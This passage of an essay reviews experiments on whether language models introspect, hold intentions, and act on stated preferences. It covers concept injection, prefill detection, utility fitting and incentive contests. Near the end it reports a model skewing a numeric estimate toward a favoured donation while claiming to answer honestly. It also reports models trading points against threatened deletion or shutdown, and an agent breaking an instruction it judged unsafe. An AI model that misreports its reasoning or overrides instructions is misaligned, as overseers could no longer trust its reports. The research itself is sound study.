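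1. The model reads a sentence, along with a request to say the word that comes to mind.
2. Lindsey replaces its answer with a random word, such as "bread". Developers call text that someone else has put in a model's mouth a *prefill*.
3. Lindsey asks the model whether it meant to say that word or whether it was an accident.

The model usually said that the forced word was an accident. In some trials, Lindsey injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced word appeared. The model then tended to accept the word as intended. It sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread, and in one case it retracted its explanation as too strange.

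Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words and counted how often Opus 4.1 denied having meant the word. Each pair was tested with no injection, with the matching concept, and with an unrelated concept, to check whether any interference would make the model accept the word. Only the matching concept had this effect, and only in certain layers. Injecting it later, during the question about whether the model had meant the word, had no similar effect. This suggests that the model's answer drew on a record of its state *before* the word appeared, and not just on whether the word seemed familiar at the time of the question.

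An outsider reading the exchange would also guess that "bread" was an accident, so the model's usual answer doesn't show privileged access. But the injection changes the model's answer, and this does show privileged access, because the text stays the same and an outsider would have to give the same verdict both times. The changed answer is wrong, since Lindsey supplied the word in every case, but the mistake reveals what the model's judgement depends on, much as an optical illusion reveals how vision works.

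This is also better evidence than the injected-thought test that a model uses the *content* of an earlier state, because a detector that responded to anything unusual wouldn't explain why the concept of bread made the model accept "bread" while an unrelated concept did not.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers a simple explanation. As a model reads, it keeps predicting what comes next and stores the results. Some of its components may later compare the word in its answer with the word it had predicted. Lindsey calls these stored predictions "intentions", in quotation marks. Injection worked best slightly over halfway through the model, a different point from the one in the injected-thought test, so the two abilities probably rely on separate mechanisms.

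Lindsey acknowledges several limits. The models fail the injected-thought test most of the time. Each experiment used only one or a few prompts, and nobody injects concepts into models in ordinary use. The injected patterns may also mean something to the model besides the word Lindsey intended. Even when a model correctly detects an injection, it may be making up the rest of what it says about the experience.

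### Whether models recognise their own words elsewhere

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs that models recognise their own replies without anyone asking. They measured how uncertain a model was about each next word, using

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each possible word. *H* is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when it is evenly split between two words. For Llama-3.1-70B, the median was 0.02 in its own replies and 1.74 in ordinary text from the web. Its own replies also left it less uncertain than other models' replies to the same questions. The same was true of every large model they tested, but not of very small ones or of one trained only to predict text.

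The researchers also found that a trained model mostly settles the topic of an open-ended reply before it writes the first word. The model became more uncertain when they began its reply on a different topic. Swapping the stored topic for another could make a model wrongly judge that its reply had been prefilled, or keep it from detecting a real prefill.

In these experiments, the model treats its own turn differently from the user's. When it could talk about many things, it settles on one. This helps answer the objection that a language model's prediction of its own next word is nothing like an intention, because the model predicts every word it reads, including the user's. However, training alone might explain the difference, since developers train models heavily on the assistant's replies and hardly at all on the user's.

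Models may also have easier ways of spotting a prefill. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models can distinguish their own earlier output from inserted text better than chance, but that they may rely on style, formatting or whether the task had gone well. An outside observer could use the same clues. These clues can't explain the effect of Lindsey's injections, but they could explain much of why models disown replies in ordinary use.

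### How well people know their own choices

People also make mistakes about their own minds. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, for example, were wrong about why they had chosen certain goods. Comșa and Shanahan cite this research, along with work by Petter Johansson and colleagues on *choice blindness*, as grounds for doubting that people have direct access to their mental states. In the best-known choice-blindness experiment, people looked at photographs of two faces and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch, and many gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected.

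Lindsey's test with the forced word has nearly the same design as the experiment with faces. In both, the experimenter swaps the result of a choice and asks the chooser about it. Claude usually disowned the substitute and people usually didn't. This doesn't show that Claude has better access to its own states, because the faces were often fairly similar, while "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. A fairer comparison would replace the model's word with one it might easily have chosen, such as "canvas" when it had been about to say "frame" after reading about a picture. If the model accepted "canvas" as its own word, it would be making the same mistake people made with the faces.

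Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which people correctly detect that something has happened but invent a story about what it was. The resemblance is striking, but the errors concern different things. The shoppers were wrong about what had caused their choice, but they knew they were choosing stockings. Even in the experiment with the faces, people knew they were answering a question about attractiveness. These human errors therefore don't show that a machine could have intentions while usually being wrong about what it was doing.

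### Why recalling a planned word isn't practical knowledge

A model that can tell whether it had planned a word has something much more limited than Anscombe's practical knowledge. Ruth, for example, has practical knowledge when she knows that she is ringing the bell to call her family to dinner.

Ruth's knowledge includes a purpose. But in Lindsey's experiment, the prompt only asks the model for whatever word comes to mind, so the model has no reason to say "bread". When it accepts the word and explains why, it invents the explanation. A planned rhyme is a slightly better case, because the model has a reason to write "rabbit" at the end of a line about a carrot. But nobody tested Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking about the rhyme before it finished the line and comparing its answer with the features for the word it had planned.

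Her knowledge also comes before the result and shapes what she does. The model finds a word in its own turn and only afterwards checks whether it matches an earlier state. This makes the model more like Tom, who had to work out that he was ringing the bell. It has better evidence than Tom, because it can use a record that nobody else in the conversation can see, but it is still using evidence to decide whether an event was its own doing.

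Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a model's implicit recognition of its own text, which affects how it continues, works through a different mechanism from its explicit reports about prefills. The mechanism for the reports becomes active only shortly before the model has to give a verdict. For Anscombe, by contrast, the understanding that makes Ruth's pulls on the rope a call to dinner is the same one Ruth expresses when she answers "Why?" If the part of a model that guides its writing is separate from the part that explains it, the model's explanations could always be correct without affecting what it does.

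Still, these experiments show that some models' reports about what they meant to say depend on earlier internal states and not just on the text. For anyone who thinks that intention requires special access, this is a rudimentary form of one ingredient.

### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey also tested whether models could control their internal states. The prompt told the model to copy out a sentence and either to think about aquariums while writing or not to think about them. Lindsey compared the model's internal activity as it wrote with the pattern for "aquariums". All the models represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them, but most still represented them a little when told not to, as a person might. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction, while mentioning that someone often thinks about aquariums had much less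 effect. In Opus 4.1 the pattern had faded by the last layer, so the model could represent aquariums without becoming more likely to write about them.

Lindsey says that this ability may not require introspection, although it looks like silent thought. The word "aquariums" is in the prompt, and Lindsey suggests that the instruction may simply mark it as worth attending to, using the same machinery that lets a model write about a topic on request. An outsider who read the prompt could predict which concept would become active.

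### Shifting a hidden score

Aoki and colleagues designed a test in which reading the prompt wouldn't help the model. They based it on experiments in which people lie in a scanner and try to make a circle on a screen grow. The size of the circle depends on a pattern in their brain activity, but nobody tells them this. People can learn to produce the pattern by trial and error, and doing so can change how attractive they find certain faces.

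In the version for language models, the model must repeat one fixed sentence and try to raise the score it receives after each repetition. The score comes from a probe that reads some property from the model's internal activity, such as how positive the sentence seems. If the probe gives a probability *p* that the sentence is positive, the score is 100*p*, rounded down. In a second condition, the researchers subtract this score from 100, so the model has to make its activity look *less* positive. A probability of 0.62 would earn 62 points in the first condition and 38 in the second. In a third condition, the score is random.

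Each session lasted 50 turns. The team tested four models from the Llama and Qwen families with sentences that varied in how positive, morally acceptable or true they were. They took readings at five depths in each model and also asked it to classify the sentences, for a total of 120 comparisons. In 45 of them, the model moved in the rewarded direction by a statistically significant amount. But the effects were all small and concentrated in one model and in the sentences about positive and negative feeling. In the case the team describes most fully, the activity grew more positive over the session in all three conditions, even when the score rewarded the opposite.

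These results count against earlier claims that models can control their internal activity in this way. Li Ji-An and colleagues showed models sentences labelled by a probe, and found that the models could then produce activity that matched a chosen label. Aoki and colleagues point out that a model could do this by noticing that one label went with kind actions and then writing, or planning to write, about a kind action. Singh and colleagues found that the words in the examples were enough to predict many of the labels.

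The new test doesn't prove that models lack control, as Aoki and colleagues acknowledge. They tested four fairly small models, and stronger ones might do better. The probes were right only 73% of the time on average, so the models were trying to improve a rather noisy score. The models also practised for much less time than developers spend training them. Still, models can change an internal state when someone names it for them, as with the aquariums, but they can hardly do so when they have to find it for themselves.

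### Control over a representation and control over a goal

A model that thinks about aquariums on request has changed what it represents, but its goal is still to follow the instruction. Similarly, a person can picture drinking the toxin in Kavka's puzzle without intending to drink it.

Failing to control a representation tells us equally little about whether a system has intentions. A woman whose conference is cancelled stops intending to catch the train to it. She changes her goal for a good reason, even though she doesn't know which pattern in her brain corresponded to the trip and can't adjust it directly. Nobody thinks that people had no intentions until they learned to control the growing circle. So Aoki and colleagues' results shouldn't count against machine intention, just as Lindsey's results about aquariums shouldn't count in its favour.

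The coding agent that broke an instruction after reading that it was unsafe is more relevant here than either experiment, because the agent seems to have responded to a reason. However, nobody tested whether it had special access to what it was doing.

### An experiment about aims

A better experiment would ask an agent about an aim that its visible behaviour doesn't reveal. Suppose a user asks a travel agent program for "a good hotel", and it books one that is cheap and close to the station. It might have been trying to save money or to shorten the walk. To find out which, researchers could adapt the method of Ward and colleagues and rerun the booking with a guarantee that the user's employer would pay for any hotel. If the agent then chose a more expensive hotel further from the station, it had probably been trying to save money.

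They would then ask the original agent why it chose that hotel, and ask the same question of a different model that had read the same record. They should also ask a copy of the agent's own model, telling it that the record came from someone else. If all three explained the choice equally well, the original agent could be explaining itself as any outside reader of the record would.

If the agent did better, the researchers could leave the record unchanged but replace some of the agent's stored results with those from a run in which it was trying to shorten the walk. They would then ask it again and tell it that the hotel had closed. An agent that knew its aim should now both say that it wanted to be near the station and look for another hotel near the station. If only its answer changed, the intervention would have affected what it says about itself but not what it is trying to do. If only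 its choice changed, the aim would be guiding the agent without its knowledge. Singh and colleagues' work suggests running a separate version with a misleading hint in the text instead of an internal change, to check that the agent isn't merely going along with whatever is prominent.

The last part would test control. The user mentions that she enjoys a long walk after a journey. Before the agent searches again, the researchers ask what it is looking for. If it has dropped the aim of shortening her walk, says so, and then searches further from the station, it can't have based its report on that search. But a model might predict the same change from the user's remark alone, so the researchers would need to repeat the swap at this point, without changing the text, and check whether the agent's answer and next search still changed together.

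## Whether language models act on the preferences they state

A travel agent program that says it wants a hotel near the station should look for one there. Suppose a language model says it would rather save pandas than cockroaches, but this preference affects nothing else it does. The model may have an opinion about pandas, or a habit of answering questions about them, but the preference isn't conative, because it doesn't move the model to act. It therefore could not give rise to an intention, since intending requires at least a thin kind of wanting.

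A person may want the rain to stop but do nothing about it, because they can't stop it. A fair test therefore has to give the model a chance to bring about what it says it prefers.

### From choices to a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the preferences of 23 language models among 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each prompt described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, and the model could answer only "A" or "B". The team asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, in case the order affected the answer.

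They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the team treated each utility as varying around an average, μ, with a variance of σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

*P* = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) ÷ √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

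Suppose every variance is 0.5, so that the square root is 1. Suppose also that a model chooses curing a thousand patients over saving sixty pandas 84% of the time, and saving the pandas over getting a parrot 69% of the time. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, the gaps in utility are 1 and 0.5. If the parrot has a utility of 0, the pandas have 0.5 and the patients 1.5. The model should therefore choose the patients over the parrot about 93% of the time, which is Φ(1.5). If it does, a single scale describes all three choices. If it usually chooses the parrot, its preferences are circular and no set of utilities will fit them well.

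Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Developers presumably never intended some of these preferences. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The team also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

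Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. But naming a painting is only another way of stating a preference, and coherence doesn't show that a preference affects behavior. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models rank the same list both by preference and alphabetically, and the models did the alphabetical ranking almost perfectly. A model can therefore rank items coherently without wanting the ones it ranks first.

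### Points against pain

A choice that requires giving something up is better evidence of a preference. Biologists sometimes test whether an animal will put up with more cold to get better food. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapted this idea for nine language models. Each model chose 1, 2 or 3, received that many points, and was told to get as many points as possible. In one version, the prompt said that choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain", which it rated on a scale from 1 to 10. In another, it said that choosing 2 would bring pleasure.

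When no pain or pleasure was at stake, every model chose 3 every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ took the points when the threatened pain was mild but gave them up when it was severe. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. GPT-4o also gave up points for enough pleasure, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

The results were stranger when the prompts described the pain in words. Command R+ gave up the points as the pain got worse, but pursued them again when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play 78% of the time when the pain was "extremely intense" but only 8% of the time when it was "excruciating". The models seem to have reacted partly to particular words. Keeling and colleagues concluded that some models have a detailed grasp of how pain and pleasure motivate behavior, which a model could have without being motivated by either.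 They didn't offer the game as a test of whether models feel anything.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced the pain with things that could actually happen to a model, such as deletion, shutdown or closer oversight, and the pleasure with free time. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 risked deletion for the points until the chance of deletion reached about 50%, but its choices didn't vary with the amount of free time on offer. Of the 48 combinations of a model and a threat or reward, only 5 showed what the team counted as a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed no trade-off at all.

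The figure of 5 is probably too low. To count as coherent, a model's choices had to shift in the same direction at every step of the scale, and with only fifty answers per step, chance could easily break the pattern. GPT-4o switched completely from one choice to the other under the threat of deletion and still didn't count as coherent.

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) returned to the original game to study the inside of a single model. It located the internal signal for pain or pleasure, then altered that signal to test whether it controls the choice. This can show how a model arrives at its answer, but in all these games the answer is a single digit and no pain, deletion or free time follows, so a model could treat the whole game as a story. Berg and Kaiser's experiment, in which a model used a tool to remove a negative pattern from its own activity, was closer to real action because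 the pattern actually existed in the model.

### Incentives that did not improve the work

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. The test covered DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Zhou and Ackerman used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to measure each model's preferences among political policies and among ways of saving animals or people of different religions and countries. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back to check them.

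Each model then entered a writing contest. It wrote an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese, and the prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. One version of the prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other one from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing what either would fund.

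When comparisons didn't end in a tie, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. More than half of all comparisons were ties.

The judges could tell better work from worse. When Zhou and Ackerman kept the outcome the same but urged the model to try as hard as it could, its entry won 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%. The models weren't already doing their best under the ordinary prompt, since urging improved their work, yet preferred outcomes brought no improvement over that prompt. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays.

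When winning would fund something plainly harmful, such as research on biological weapons aimed at ethnic groups, the models that didn't refuse did write worse entries, which won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no outcome attached. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an informal account of the study, mentions that models also seemed to write worse for political policies they ranked very low, but no better for those they ranked high. This fits an Anthropic result, described in *do llms have stable preferences*, that Claude Opus 4's strongest reported preference was against harmful tasks.

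The models may not have believed that an essay about cycle lanes could save sixty pandas. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* answers that harmful outcomes changed the writing even though they appeared in the same unlikely contests, and that the models' written reasoning seldom showed suspicion. The first point is weaker because developers train models to react to any mention of biological weapons, and that reaction may not depend on believing the story.

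### What models say about their motivation

Three months earlier, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked five older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and small models from the Llama and Mistral families) to rate their motivation to do each of about 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings, and counting to a billion got a low one. The ratings changed little when the researchers asked again.

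In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of tasks. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. The researchers stopped each model before it started its chosen task, so this part of the study measured only the choice. When models did carry out tasks, their earlier ratings correlated at 0.33 with the quality of the work, 0.31 with the apparent effort and 0.18 with the length of the work.

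These correlations are hard to interpret because the tasks differed so much. No model can count to a billion in one reply, so a low rating for that task may be a prediction that the model will fail. Some ratings also seem to come from descriptions of people. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which survey participants expected of humans but not of AI systems.

Nahum and colleagues also added a sentence before the task, meant to raise or lower the model's motivation. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference reduced both its effort and the quality of its work. But that sentence ended "so there is no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try. Promising $1,000 for success raised the motivation models reported and made them more likely to choose the task, but promises and encouragement didn't consistently improve the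 work.

The two studies mostly measured different things. Nahum and colleagues compared a model's attitudes to different tasks, while Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed what success would bring about. A cook may take more care over baking than over washing up, yet bake no better when the cake is for a charity he likes. Where the studies overlap, they largely agree that the prospect of a good result doesn't reliably make a model work better, while some discouraging or harmful prompts make it work worse.

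### Choosing and trying

Other experiments suggest that preferences affect what models choose much more than how well they work. Slama and colleagues used each model's choices between pairs to work out how it ranked 72 donation recipients. When a user later asked which of two recipients to give to, the models' advice followed their rankings very closely, with correlations of 0.94 or more. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low. But when correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no clear difference. The largest improvement was less than one percentage point. The team found no effect on longer tasks with tools, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

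Recommending a donation is very close to stating a preference, so the agreement there isn't surprising. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports an influence that is harder to dismiss. A user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise, or the reverse. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side of the threshold that helped the good cause. In one case, where the good cause would get the donation if the estimate was below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept revising until it reached 36 million, while writing that it was giving an honest answer.

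To shift its estimate in the direction that favored the donation, a model had to connect its number to the threshold and the threshold to the donation. Associating giraffes with good causes would not make the estimate rise under one rule and fall under the other. This looks like choosing a means to an end. But if Claude kept lowering its estimate because of the donation, that wasn't the reason it gave, so it did badly by Anscombe's standard of knowing what one is doing and why.

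The same team asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often chose the activities they had said they liked. In an exploratory experiment, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, an exception to the general pattern.

A model's preferences can also look different when it plays with another player. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the same models' preferences from single decisions and from their choices in strategic games. The single decisions suggested more concern for a partner's payoff and for the environment than the games did.

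### Three ways to read the results

*Do LLMs Have Desires?* recommends assuming that these models have no desires until someone finds evidence that they do. On this view, a model's answers about pandas reflect associations it learned from text, which can be orderly without leading the model to act. Slama and colleagues think their own results probably reflect such associations. But the giraffe experiment provides some of the evidence that *Do LLMs Have Desires?* asks for, at least in the models that Betley and colleagues tested.

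The models might instead have desires that don't affect how well they write in a contest. A professional translator who loves pandas would probably translate a passage just as well if her fee went to giraffes. Her work habits don't depend on who benefits, and translating one passage carefully is an indirect way to help an animal. In the giraffe experiment, by contrast, the model's answer alone decided where the money went. Zhou and Ackerman didn't run their contest with people, so we don't know how much better people would write for a cause they preferred.

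Slama and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation for their small effects, that the trained assistant's wish to do what the user asks outweighs everything else. This is consistent with the finding that urging improved the work, because the urging changed what the user was asking for, from an adequate essay to the best one possible, while the pandas didn't. The explanation attributes one very strong desire to the model, which a dispositional theory of desire would accept as genuine.

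As a general claim about language models, the view that they lack desires now looks the least likely of the three, but the experiments don't show which of the other two is right. Zhou and Ackerman left out the newest frontier models because of the cost. Betley and colleagues tested more powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on different tasks, so the newer models' results may be due to the models, the tasks or both. Developers have released stronger models since.

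### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could give an agent two essays to write and ten drafts to divide between them. The user would say that she needs both essays but doesn't mind how the agent divides the drafts. If one essay won its contest, a sponsor would save pandas, and if the other won, the sponsor would fund something the agent ranks low. The researchers would swap the outcomes between the essays in half the trials, in case one topic needed more work.

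An agent that wrote more drafts of whichever essay could save pandas would seem to have a preference that can affect its actions when the user's wishes leave it a choice. To check this, the researchers could adapt the causal test of intention by telling the agent that the sponsor has already paid to save the pandas, whichever essay wins. If the agent had been writing the extra drafts for the pandas' sake, it should now divide its drafts evenly. If it still favoured the same essay, the mere mention of pandas was probably affecting it.

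Slama and colleagues suggest comparing models that have had different amounts of helpfulness training. Researchers could do this with the original contest, where the agent writes only one essay. If the wish to help was outweighing the agent's preferences, versions with less of this training should write better for the outcomes they prefer. If the contest doesn't engage those preferences, less training should make no difference there, though the agent would still favour the pandas when dividing its drafts. If the newest models showed no effect in either task, however little of this training they had, that would greatly strengthen the case that their stated preferences are not desires.
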